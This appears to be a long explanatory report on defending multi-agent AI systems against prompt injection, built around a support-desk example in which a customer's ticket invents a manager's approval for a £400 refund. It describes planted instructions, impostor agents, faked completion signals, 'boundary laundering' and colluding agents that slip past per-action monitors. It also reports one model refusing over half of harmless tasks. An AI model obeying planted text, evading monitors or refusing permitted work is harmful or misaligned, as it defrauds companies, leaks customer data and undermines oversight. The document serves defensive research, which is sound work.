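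Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao got a worse result when they ran Progent on a slightly different version of AgentDojo. With Progent, the agent completed 68 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with about 81 percent without a defence and 78 percent with their own tokens. They attribute the loss to policies that blocked legitimate calls by permitting only the values the model had expected. They have an interest in the comparison, but both systems faced the same 949 attacks, which makes the results more comparable than figures from separate papers.

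*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that a model that updates policies has to filter out hostile instructions correctly. Progent's approval step helps with hostile instructions only if someone uses it. Shi and colleagues measured its 1.0 percent rate in a deliberate worst case, with the software accepting every request for wider permissions. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the requests.

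### Administrators and service accounts

Companies already apply least privilege to system administrators and to service accounts, which programs use to log in. They often give administrators no permanent access and instead lend them a powerful account for each job. SecureWorld's *AI Agents Don't Have to Follow Directions* recommends treating agents the same way, but offers no measurements. The chipmaker NVIDIA recommends limiting an agent's network access to the addresses its task needs, and keeping keys and passwords where the agent can't get them. The support desk's mail agent could then send messages through a gateway without holding the mail server's password, so an attacker who took over the agent couldn't steal the password from it.

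Organizations can also sort accounts into tiers, so that an account that controls the whole network is barred from logging in to an ordinary laptop. This rule would have removed the arrow from the trainee's laptop to the technician's account.

Agents need almost the opposite rule. An attack can spread from the ticket reader without anyone logging in to it, because the ticket reader passes text up to agents with more power. A tiered agent system would put all agents that read strangers' text at the bottom, and the agents above would accept only a narrow range of answers from those agents.

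The study by Dunagan and colleagues is still the best measurement of what such rules achieve. Simple limits on powerful accounts left hundreds of dangerous starting points, while Heat-ray left 41. The study did not involve agents, but it shows how little a rule can achieve when it is applied to each account separately. Trimming each subagent's list of tools is a rule of that kind.

### Do narrow permissions break the work?

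Many developers grant broad permissions because they can't predict what an agent will need, and an agent that stops halfway through a job is annoying and sometimes costly. The measured losses from restricting permissions range from 2 points with Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tokens to about 13 in their test of Progent. A company that handles thousands of complaints might accept a loss of 2 points but would notice a loss of 13.

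A task can continue after a call is refused. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, models that had just received a refusal did something safe next in 54 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. The experiment counted doing nothing more as safe, so these percentages don't measure how many tasks the models finished.

Progent's approval step seems to address the worry about unpredictable tasks, because only 6 percent of the policy changes on AgentDojo widened the permissions, but it may still produce more requests than a manager can read carefully. At that rate, if the support desk handles 200 complaints a day and each one leads to five policy changes, the manager receives 60 requests a day for wider permissions. Benchmark tasks are also shorter and tidier than much real work, so both the number of requests and the loss of usefulness could be higher in practice.

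The objection is strongest for a general assistant or a coding agent, which may need almost any permission. It is weaker for subagents, because companies usually create them for narrow jobs. A company knows in advance, for example, that the ticket reader won't need to change a customer's record. It can therefore fix the permissions of its reading agents ahead of time with almost no effort, and reserve expiring tokens and approvals for the few agents that move money or send messages.

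Deciding which actions a stranger's message may trigger in those few agents is much harder. The records agent needs permission to issue refunds, and most refunds begin with a customer's complaint. Mellafe Zuvic's checks on each call partly solve this, since they can cap the amount and restrict the recipient without verifying the complaint. A £20 cap would have stopped the £400 credit to the customer with the invented approval, but the same customer could still ask for £20.

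## Trust boundaries between agents

A £20 cap limits what a false complaint can cost, but it doesn't help the records agent tell a false complaint from a true one. Telling them apart requires a person or program to check the claim as it passes between agents. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests need checking because they pass between parties that should not fully trust each other. The support desk has an obvious one between its customers and the ticket reader. The boundary between the ticket reader and every agent that acts on its notes or reports is easier to overlook because the company owns both sides.

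### Sender, permission and origin

Authentication establishes who sent a message, authorisation whether that sender may request what it contains, and provenance where the content originally came from. A message can pass one of these checks and fail another, as three messages to the records agent illustrate:

| Message | Who sent it? | May the sender ask for this? | Where did the content come from? |
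|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's program, posing as the ticket reader, asks for a refund | Fails | Not reached | Not reached |
| The ticket reader asks for every customer's address | Passes | Fails | Not reached |
| The ticket reader notes that a manager approved a £400 refund | Passes | Passes | Fails, because the customer made the claim |

A digital signature verifies only who sent a message. The sender computes a code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver can confirm that only a holder of that key could have produced it. Signatures would stop the outsider's program, but the real ticket reader has a valid key and signs whatever it writes, including a customer's lie or an instruction that an attacker planted.

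Paul and Nandy added signatures to their financial-analysis system, along with a record of the agents that had contributed to each message. The success rate of attacks through messages between agents fell from 31 to 2.8 percent. The rate for attacks through documents and tools stayed at 43 percent, because hostile text in a document reaches an agent before there is any message to sign. Paul and Nandy attribute the improvement to the fact that an attacker who injects instructions can't forge a valid signature. That is true of an impostor, but in one of the attacks they list as blocked, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output, which it could sign. The record of contributors may have stopped that attack, or the test messages may have lacked signatures. Paul and Nandy didn't test the signatures and the record separately. They also report a success rate of 4.2 percent with all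 four defences in place, but the rates in their table average 3.2 percent over the 14 attacks.

### Three unguarded boundaries

*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) argues that current systems leave three boundaries unchecked. The content boundary separates retrieved data from instructions. The delegation boundary separates an agent's announced plan from what the agents then do. The identity boundary separates a real agent from any other process that answers in its place.

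They began with 147 traces, step-by-step records of ordinary runs in which nobody was attacking. Human reviewers had already marked 836 errors in them. Bappy and colleagues selected the errors that an attacker could cause on purpose and that spread beyond the step where they began, which left 452 errors in 108 traces. They sorted these into four classes and turned each class into an attack:

| Attack | Boundary | Traces with a similar ordinary error | Attack success, by model |
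|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Content | 102 | 61–72% |
| One poisoned answer accepted without a second opinion | Delegation | 78 | 79–83% |
| A false signal that the work is finished | Delegation | 56 | 81–86% |
| An impostor in an agent's place | Identity | 77 | 76–78% |

The traces support the first row less well than the count of 102 suggests. In the example for prompt injection, an agent claimed to have learned something from its search agent, although no search agent had run. The example therefore shows a system accepting a claim that an agent made up, not one obeying a retrieved page. Some of the traces also came from a single-agent coding system, which has no boundaries between agents. Bappy and colleagues point out that all 147 traces had received perfect security scores, and they conclude that existing tests miss these weaknesses. But nobody attacked these runs, so perfect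 scores would be expected.

They built a pipeline of ten agents for the attacks: an orchestrator, a planner, two researchers, an analyst, a coder, a reviewer, a critic, a summariser and a validator. They ran it on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and report 1,080 attack runs and 90 runs without an attack. These totals don't match the 20 tasks they describe, which would give only 720 attack runs (20 tasks × 4 attacks × 3 versions of each attack × 3 models). Thirty tasks would give both reported totals, so the 20 is probably a mistake.

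They also call prompt injection the most effective attack, although it had the lowest success rates of the four. It did reduce the accuracy of the final answers the most, so "most damaging" would fit their results better.

Later agents usually failed to correct the mistakes that a successful attack caused. The pipeline got back to a correct answer at most 22 percent of the time, and less than 10 percent of the time after an injection or a false signal of completion. Although the pipeline had a reviewer, a critic and a validator, injected text typically passed through four to six handoffs. In the poisoned-answer attack, however, the attacker also faked the reviewer's and critic's verdicts, so that attack doesn't test how well honest reviewers would have done.

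### Structure or model?

Bappy and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the structure of the pipeline and only marginally on the choice of model. They base this on success varying less between models than between attacks. They report a gap of 25 points between attacks and at most 7 between models, although their own range for injection spans 11 points.

But Bappy and colleagues used the same pipeline in every run and never changed its structure, so the 25 points measure how the attacks differ from one another. Part of that difference also comes from the scoring. An injection counted as a success if it passed through at least two handoffs without being flagged, whereas a false completion signal counted as a success if the agents carried out less than half the plan. The researchers also give an equation for attack success that has no term for the model. Because they left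 the model out when they defined the quantities, the equation restates their conclusion and can't support it.

Three models would be too few to generalize from in any case, because the success of planted instructions can depend heavily on the model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 949 attacks against five models in one fixed arrangement of agents. Without any added protection, the attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5.

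The conclusion still holds in two narrower cases. No model can tell an impostor from the real agent when their messages look exactly the same, or check a source it never sees, so a company has to add those checks to the system itself. To find out whether structure matters more than the model in general, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment.

### When a name earns too much trust

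Even an accurate identity can mislead an orchestrator. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* tested whether a subagent's displayed name changes how much an orchestrator relies on it. The orchestrator had no direct access to files and had to work through four subagents. Three served the user, and the fourth had a private goal that made it careless or harmful. A roster described each subagent by its model, its price tier or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, and in some tasks the descriptions were false. The 1,890 tasks came from 30 scenarios, such as a poisoned add-on or a web page with a planted instruction. Eight orchestrator models working in up to three software frameworks produced 27,826 valid runs.

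With accurate family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9 percent of tasks. When the labels were reversed, so that relatives appeared as outsiders and vice versa, the figure rose to 74.6 percent. The risky answer determined the system's final action in 18.1 percent of tasks with accurate labels and 25.3 percent with reversed ones, a smaller increase. The labels may not explain all of this, because each combination of settings was tested with only one of four line-ups of models, so tasks with different labels could also have used different models.

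Averaged over 16 systems, the orchestrator acted on a subagent's risky answer in 72.0 percent of cases where another subagent contradicted it. That figure excludes the many runs without a contradiction. When the orchestrator could consult as few subagents as it liked, 73.2 percent of tasks produced no contradicting evidence.

The researchers also tested software that proved the labels accurate by confirming which model each subagent ran on. With MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator, the average harm at the end of a task, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose in all three frameworks: from 17.6 to 24.1, from 20.6 to 23.4 and from 16.7 to 16.9. The last change is too small to mean much. The researchers' explanation is that proof makes the label more credible, but a subagent with a genuine identity can still have a harmful goal. Hiding the labels improved most of the other measures but slightly raised the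 final harm in two of the three frameworks.

A verified badge on the support desk's ticket reader would likewise be accurate, but it would not show whether a manager had approved the refund.

### Labels that follow the text

In information-flow control, software outside the models labels data by origin, carries the labels along as agents use the data, and checks them before an agent does anything consequential. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with access control, which only determines whether an agent may use a tool.

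Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES. Its basic procedure has three steps:

1. When a tool returns data, the software labels it. A customer's ticket is untrusted, for example, and a payment record is trusted.
2. When a model writes something, the software gives the output the least trusted label of anything the model had read.
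3. Before a consequential tool call, the software checks the labels on the decision to make the call and on the details of the call. If the policy requires trusted data and any of it is untrusted, the software refuses.

For an output based on inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the second step is

label(output) = label(*x*₁) ⊔ label(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ),

where ⊔ gives "untrusted" if any of the labels is untrusted. Labels for secrecy combine in a similar way. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla.

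When the ticket claiming that a manager approved a £400 refund arrives, the software labels it untrusted and records the customer as its writer. The ticket reader shortens it to "manager approved £400 refund", which leaves out the customer. The summary's label still names the customer, because the software bases the label on what the model read. Summarising can't make the label more trusted, since nobody can tell exactly which parts of an input shaped a model's output. The notes file has to store the label with the note. Once the records agent opens the note, its later decisions are also untrusted, so the software blocks its attempt to credit the account. If the company sends such cases to the support manager, the request can show that the claim of approval came from the customer.

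The same rule would block a legitimate refund. To pay one, the company needs a trusted reason, such as a duplicate charge in the payment records or an approval that the manager entered after logging in. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that an authenticated origin, such as signed technical documentation, might justify a less restrictive label. Signatures are more useful here than between agents because they come from the original source, not from an agent repeating what it has read.

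### Working with untrusted text

Under the basic procedure, an agent that has read a single ticket can do very little, because everything it writes from then on is untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. The main model receives a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without seeing the text. To get information about the text, it can query a second model that has no tools. The company can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list, and let the main model read it. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a planted instruction.

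A short answer can easily contain a lie, though. If the main model asks whether a manager approved the refund, a false "yes" is enough for the customer to get it. A company that accepts short answers as safe has to limit them to questions the customer can be trusted to answer, such as whether the ticket is about billing.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a variation that would suit the ticket reader, which has to search the help pages after reading a ticket. A subagent that reads untrusted text can keep its tools, but it takes on a label that restricts how it can use them afterwards. The result it returns to the parent is also labelled, and the parent takes on the label if it reads the result.

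Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the collection of tasks with planted injections. An ordinary agent fell for 152 of them. With FIDES and its policies, none succeeded. But the agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks:

| Share of tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
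| Labels and policies only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with placeholders | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The placeholders recovered part of the loss in every area except travel, where the policies already permitted most of the necessary tools and GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model, the travel figure rose from 41 to 68 percent. The policy was meant to cause many of the banking failures, because the task was to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. The support desk's work is similar, since a ticket is a stranger's request for the company to do something.

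The security result depended on favourable labelling. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if AgentDojo contained an attack that used it. A real company would have to guess where attacks would come from, and one wrongly trusted field would let an attacker through. FIDES also doesn't stop text that misleads without changing the agent's plan, such as an email that leads the agent to write a false summary. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that FIDES's guarantee of secrecy ignores what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if the mail agent writes only to customers under investigation for fraud, the arrival of an email reveals the investigation whatever the email contains.

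### Untrusted data that becomes an instruction

FIDES protects a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving every agent in a system this kind of protection doesn't make the system safe. They used CaMeL, a design in which one model writes a short program from the user's request before it sees any outside data. A second model, without tools, reads the data when the program runs. Hostile text in the data can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a step.

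In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked an orchestrator to send a coworker a summary of some job applications over Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator treated the planted text as data and kept to their programs. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into its brief to a notification agent. That agent treated the brief, including the planted instruction, as its user's request and wrote a program that included the extra email. All three agents had followed their own rules. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that protecting agents one by one can't give a general guarantee if one agent can put a tool's output in another agent's instructions.

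Individual protection is still worth having. When tested against the data theft that Naik and colleagues had demonstrated, it stopped the attack in all five trials, because the planted text could no longer make the database agent run an extra query.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each brief in two. One part contains instructions, and the software rejects it if any of it depends on a tool's output. The other part carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see, and the labels travel with it. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among an orchestrator and two to four subagents:

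| Model | Attack success, no protection | Each agent protected | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no protection | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

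Protecting each agent removed nearly all the successful attacks, and the rest all used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL removed those too. Without protection, Flash-Lite had a low attack success rate, probably because it managed to do so little.

With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell by more than 20 points, and the defense stopped no attacks because none had worked without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show the model is immune, since the attacks were fixed in advance and a determined attacker would adapt. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, people found attacks that worked on every leading model tested. Those are the kind of attacks a company using a strong model would need multi-CaMeL to stop. The loss in completed tasks may be smaller than the table suggests. Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks,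 perhaps because they resembled a security test, and on the rest its completion rate fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 percent. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 8 points, though Fable 5's fell by about 20.

Most failures occurred because the program was complete before the agent had seen any data. If the data showed that the job needed another step, the agent couldn't add one. Sometimes a subagent couldn't find the machine or dates the user had asked about and returned figures for something similar, which the orchestrator's program then used as if they were the ones requested.

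The false refund could still be paid. If the orchestrator's program pays a refund when the ticket mentions a manager's approval, a customer can get one by lying about the approval, and the system will have followed its plan exactly. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any policies on the data itself, so a company would have to add one that requires the approval to come from a trusted source. Their guarantee also covers only agents that communicate through briefs and replies, in a tree where each agent has one parent, so it doesn't cover the support desk's shared notes file. Their software also inherits a fault from CaMeL and can miss some indirect ways that data influences a result.

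*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to a looser network of agents, but a language model assigns them. It marks events such as reading sensitive data or sending something outside, holds back irreversible actions, and examines the whole chain of events before releasing them. On four sets of tests, it reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3 to 12.7 percent, while completion of harmless tasks fell by only 4 to 5 points. It added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful job. When attackers disguised their requests, their success rate rose to as much as 32.3 percent. The tests mostly concern harmful requests that the system splits into innocent-looking parts, so they are weaker evidence about attacks through a stranger's text in a ticket. SafeFlow kept far more of the agents' usefulness than multi-CaMeL did, but it can't offer a guarantee, because the model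 that assigns the labels can be wrong.

### Segmentation and zero trust

Network engineers have long used segmentation and zero trust to protect machines that shouldn't trust one another. Segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks connections between them unless a rule allows them. Zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the network. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying these ideas to agents, but reports no measurements. Each agent would be paired with a separate program that it can't alter, which would allow, edit or refuse every message and outside call. By default, an agent couldn't contact anyone, and each task would come with permission to send certain data to certain recipients for a stated purpose.

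Some of it carries over well. The support desk could block the ticket reader from contacting the mail agent, and limit the mail agent to addresses in the customer's record. Neither rule depends on a model recognising an attack, and the second would have stopped the theft in Naik and colleagues' experiment, where the stolen data had to reach the attacker's own address.

The comparison fails where agents have to communicate. A firewall can refuse a connection that nobody needs, and Microsoft could have cut the link between its test application and its corporate mail without disrupting anyone's work. The support desk can't cut the link between the ticket reader and the orchestrator, because the ticket reader's job is to report to the orchestrator. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that controlling connections can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved recipient, but not from sharing too much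 with an approved one. They propose also checking each message's sender, recipient, task and labels. Zero trust has the same limitation if it checks only identity and permission, because the ticket reader's false note passes both checks.

A company can restrict what the ticket reader passes to the orchestrator by limiting its reports to fixed fields, but those fields also leave out anything unusual that an honest customer says. A customer might write that a double charge has left them unable to pay their rent, and the orchestrator would receive only "billing error". The company could keep such details by showing the full ticket to a person, or to an agent that can neither issue refunds nor brief an agent that can.

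## Where to place monitoring

An agent that reads full tickets but can't act on them could also check the other agents' work for signs of an attack. Few companies have the resources to check everything their agents read, write and do, so they have to choose where to look. For the support desk, the best places are probably where strangers' text comes in and where agents take consequential actions, with records that connect the two.

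### Four positions

The support desk could monitor the orchestrator's record, the individual subagents, the messages between agents, or the tool calls that change records and send external mail. To monitor those calls, it would put a gateway in front of the tools.

| Position | What a monitor can read there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's record | The manager's request, every brief and every report | Tickets, the notes file, subagents' tool calls |
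| Each subagent | Everything that agent reads and does | What other agents do with its output |
| Messages between agents | Briefs and reports, plus notes if the company treats the file as a channel | The sources behind each message |
| Gateway | Every record change and outside email, with the account, amount or recipient | Why the agent made the call |

The orchestrator's record gives the best overview. *InconLens* (2026), a tool for diagnosing inconsistent agents, uses the orchestrator's messages as a summary of a job's progress. A monitor there could detect that a request to settle billing complaints had turned into a request for every customer's address. In the false refund example, though, the record would contain only a report that a manager had approved £400, and nothing to contradict it.

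A monitor on the ticket reader has both the ticket and the note, so it can detect that the note leaves out who claimed the approval. But it can't predict whether anyone will act on the note. The gateway, by contrast, receives a request to credit £400 to an account just before the money moves, but it doesn't receive the ticket.

How a company attaches a monitor also determines whether the monitor can block messages. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe three basic arrangements. A "sidecar" runs beside one agent and intercepts its messages, while a proxy sits between all the agents. Either can block a message. A listener receives copies of all messages and adds no delay, but it can only raise an alarm after delivery. They built only the listener and compared the three arrangements by reasoning.

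### Choke points

The ticket reader can cause a record change in two ways:

- ticket → ticket reader → orchestrator → records agent → record change
- ticket → ticket reader → notes file → records agent → record change

Monitoring only the orchestrator misses the path through the notes file. It can also miss an attack that starts with a customer's reply, because the mail agent reads replies and can send mail by itself. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, makes the general point that filtering one message is not enough if an attacker can get the same effect by another route.

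A choke point is a place that every path from an entry point to a given harmful action must pass through. The gateway is a choke point for record changes and outside mail, provided the tools accept calls from nowhere else. Otherwise, an intruder who stole the records agent's key could bypass it. The ticket reader is a choke point only for attacks that begin with a ticket. If the company later adds an agent that reads live chat, strangers could get in through that agent without passing the ticket reader, but any record changes or outside mail that resulted would still go through the gateway.

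Researchers studied where to place monitoring in computer networks before anyone applied the problem to agents. An attack graph maps the steps an intruder could take towards a goal. *Synthesis of Proactive Sensor Placement In Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (2022) addresses where to put a limited number of sensors to maximise the chance of detecting the intruder before they reach the goal. *Exact and approximation algorithms for sensor placement against DDoS attacks* (2022) examines how to defend against floods of hostile traffic by using the fewest sensors that would cover every route from the attackers to their targets.

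Sensors also miss things. *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives each sensor a probability of detection and assumes that, on a given path, sensors succeed or fail independently. The chance of detecting an intruder on that path is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the detection probabilities of the sensors along it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor on the orchestrator's record detects 80 percent of the attacks that pass through it, and that the gateway, with less information, detects 40 percent.

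| Monitors | Attack through the orchestrator | Attack through the notes file |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's record | 80% | 0% |
| Gateway | 40% | 40% |
| Both | 88% | 40% |

If 90 percent of attacks went through the orchestrator, monitoring its record would detect 72 percent of all attacks, while monitoring the gateway would detect only 40 percent. If most attacks used the notes file, monitoring the gateway would detect more. A company that doesn't know which path attackers will take has good reason to start with the gateway, because it covers every path.

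The company could also change the paths so that the records agent takes information only from the orchestrator. The orchestrator would then be a choke point for record changes, and a monitor there would no longer miss half the paths. This might cost less than a second monitor, but the orchestrator would have to pass on every note.

### Tests of placement

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 72 of 92 papers put their main defence before the agent starts to reason, and the other 20 put it afterwards. According to *AgentSoV* (2026), checks during a job usually run either at fixed points or at every relevant step, and checking every step takes a lot of compute when a model has to judge each one.

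*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the most direct test of which channels between agents most need a monitor. Its main system resembles the support desk. Five agents handle customer contact, the database, company policy, transactions and supervision, and together they decide on refunds, exchanges and repairs. The researchers replaced the messages on one channel at a time with plausible false information and counted how often a correct decision became wrong. The most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for 59 percent of the successful attacks.

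MESA predicts which channels those are without attack data. It ranks each channel on eight measures and averages the ranks. Six measures describe the layout, such as whether information could take another route. The other two are how far accuracy on ordinary tasks falls when the channel is removed and when it is filled with empty messages.

They then added a real detector, which checks a message's claims against the receiving agent's other evidence and replaces suspicious messages with neutral text.

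| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Monitoring a well-chosen fifth of the channels prevented almost as many attacks as monitoring all of them, and it disrupted less honest work. But two thirds of the attacks succeeded even with a monitor on every channel. Once the company monitors that fifth, it would gain more from a better detector than from monitoring more channels.

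The experiment used small open models and let the attacker alter any channel, which a customer can't do. False messages from internal agents did the most damage, but an outsider would have to compromise one of those agents first. Li and colleagues also limited the attacker to channels that outsiders could influence and protected only the highest-ranked one. The largest improvement was in a layout with a central agent, where the attacker's success rate fell from 16.3 to 10.4 percent. False information was also more effective when it came from the database than from the customer-facing agent, because the other agents treated database reports as facts. That is a reason to monitor customers' text before it goes into a record or a notes file.

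Li and colleagues compared channels with one another, but not with a gateway. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that examines each action separately, which is closer to a gateway. On coding tasks, the monitor lowered a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points, although it ran on a much smaller model than the agent. It gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded, probably because each action can look harmless when only the combination does damage. A gateway that judged every £20 credit separately could likewise miss that one customer had received ten of them, so it should keep a running total for each customer.

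### The case for the orchestrator's record

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call the orchestrator's record "the natural place to watch" when a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking parts. The orchestrator sends these parts to different subagents, so each subagent's record contains only one part, while the orchestrator's contains all of them.

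That argument is sound for a dishonest user, though they didn't test it on a system with several agents. It is weaker for the support desk, where the manager is honest and the attacker is a customer. The hostile text reaches the ticket reader first, and the orchestrator's record may contain only a harmless-looking paraphrase of it, as in the data theft that Naik and colleagues demonstrated with Claude as the orchestrator.

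Their experiments give better guidance on what a monitor should judge. They built about 6,200 conversations between a user, one agent and its tools, some with planted instructions and some with a harmful job split into parts. One monitor read the whole conversation and judged whether its tasks were harmful together. Another read the same text but judged only the agent's current action. Each score below is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful conversation as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

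| What the monitor judged | Harmful job split into parts | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks in the conversation | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |

Judging the action barely reduced detection of split jobs and greatly improved detection of planted instructions. This supports monitoring near the tool calls, with enough context to interpret them. However, the conversations were synthetic, and one model wrote nearly all the agents' messages and tool results.

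Pramod and colleagues also measured whether monitors raised the alarm in time. They credited a monitor only if its first alarm came after the agent had committed to something harmful and no later than the tool call that completed the harm. With planted instructions, this window typically covered just two messages. The monitor that judged actions still raised its first alarm within the window in 95 percent of cases, with false alarms allowed on up to 10 percent of harmless conversations. Reviewing the logs the next morning would be too late to prevent the harm.

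### How Hopper follows an intruder

Security teams face a similar problem with logins, because one login rarely looks suspicious by itself. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that detects lateral movement by reconstructing the path a login belongs to. The system uses records that most companies already keep, which list each login's account, the two machines it connects and the time.

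Imagine an intruder on the trainee's laptop. They log in to a shared server as the trainee, steal the technician's password there and use it to log in to the payroll server. Hopper would handle the records like this:

1. **Remove routine entries.** Many recorded "logins" are print jobs or automatic file copying, and give nobody useful access.
2. **Join logins into paths.** Hopper links two logins if the earlier one ended on the machine where the later one began, within the previous 24 hours. The payroll login therefore links back to the trainee's.
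3. **Infer who caused the path.** It began on the trainee's laptop, so Hopper attributes all of it to the trainee, whatever account the last login used.
4. **Look for a change of credentials.** The path switches from the trainee's account to the technician's.
5. **Look for an unusual destination.** The trainee has not used the payroll server in the past 30 days, so Hopper raises an alarm.

If the technician had also logged in to the shared server that day, the records would not show which of the two people opened the connection to payroll. In such cases, Hopper scores how rare the path is and raises alarms only for the most suspicious paths, up to a daily limit that the company chooses.

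Ho and colleagues tested Hopper on more than 780 million logins at Dropbox, the file-storage company, over 15 months. The data included one attack that Dropbox's own security testers staged, and the researchers added 326 simulated ones. Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5 percent, and averaged just under nine false alarms a day. The best earlier system would have produced almost eight times as many false alarms to detect the same number of attacks.

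The first two months of data served only to establish what was normal. In the remaining 396 days, Hopper raised 3,560 false alarms on 713.6 million logins:

3,560 ÷ 713.6 ≈ 5 false alarms per million logins.

That figure flatters the system, because step 1 had removed more than 99 percent of the logins. Only 2.94 million were left to analyse:

3,560 ÷ 2.94 ≈ 1,210 false alarms per million logins.

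The higher figure is a better guide for agents, since changing a customer's record is more like a meaningful login than a print job. If that rate applied to a support desk that made 1,000 consequential tool calls a day, staff would get slightly more than one false alarm a day.

Dropbox knew of no intrusion during the period except the staged attack. A security team can still handle nine alarms a day. Hopper missed 18 attacks, but it would have detected nine of them if the data had described machines and their owners correctly. Dropbox also restricts its employees' access carefully. Ho and colleagues point out that at a company where everyone has broad permissions, an intruder may never need to change credentials, and Hopper would have much less to detect.

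### Tracing a tool call to its cause

An attack on the support desk would not produce the sign that Hopper looks for, because the agents would carry out the attacker's wishes through their usual accounts. Even in an ordinary job, work passes between the agents' accounts all day.

A version of Hopper for agents would link each tool call to the request and the content that caused it, then check whether the people at the start of the chain had the authority for it. The chain behind the false refund runs

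£400 credit ← records agent ← notes file ← ticket reader ← ticket ← customer.

The support manager's request is also in the chain, but the manager asked only for the complaints to be settled. The approval comes from the customer, who is allowed to request a refund but not to approve one.

Nearly every refund starts with a customer, so an alarm for each one would be useless. Hopper avoids this problem by requiring both a change of credentials and an unusual destination. The support desk could likewise raise an alarm only when a chain starts with a stranger and the call also does something that tickets rarely lead to, such as crediting another person's account, writing to a new address or relying on an approval that no manager entered.

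The cause of a call would be more ambiguous than in Hopper's login records. If the records agent has read notes on 40 complaints, any of them could have influenced its next call. The company could reduce the ambiguity by starting a new records agent for each complaint and giving it only the notes on that complaint, so that each call would have few possible causes.

Several research systems do part of this. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a gateway receives each tool call with a record of where its arguments came from. A fast classifier allows or blocks the clear cases and escalates the ambiguous ones. The agent itself reports the sources, however, so a misled agent may name the wrong one. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) relies less on the agent's own account. A separate process reads only the user's request and the list of tools, and works out what the request permits before any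 outside text can influence it. The software then compares the agent's actions with those permissions and checks their details against what the tools actually returned.

*AgentSentry* (2026), a different system despite its name, warns that knowing where text came from doesn't establish that the user authorised the action. Honest and hostile tickets arrive through the same tool and leave similar traces, so someone still has to specify which actions a customer's ticket may trigger.

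### What the logs need to record

Tracing these chains requires a log with an identifier that stays with the manager's request as it passes from agent to agent. The log must also record each agent's brief, what the agent read and who wrote it, and every tool call with its arguments. When one agent saves a note and another opens it, the log has to link the two events.

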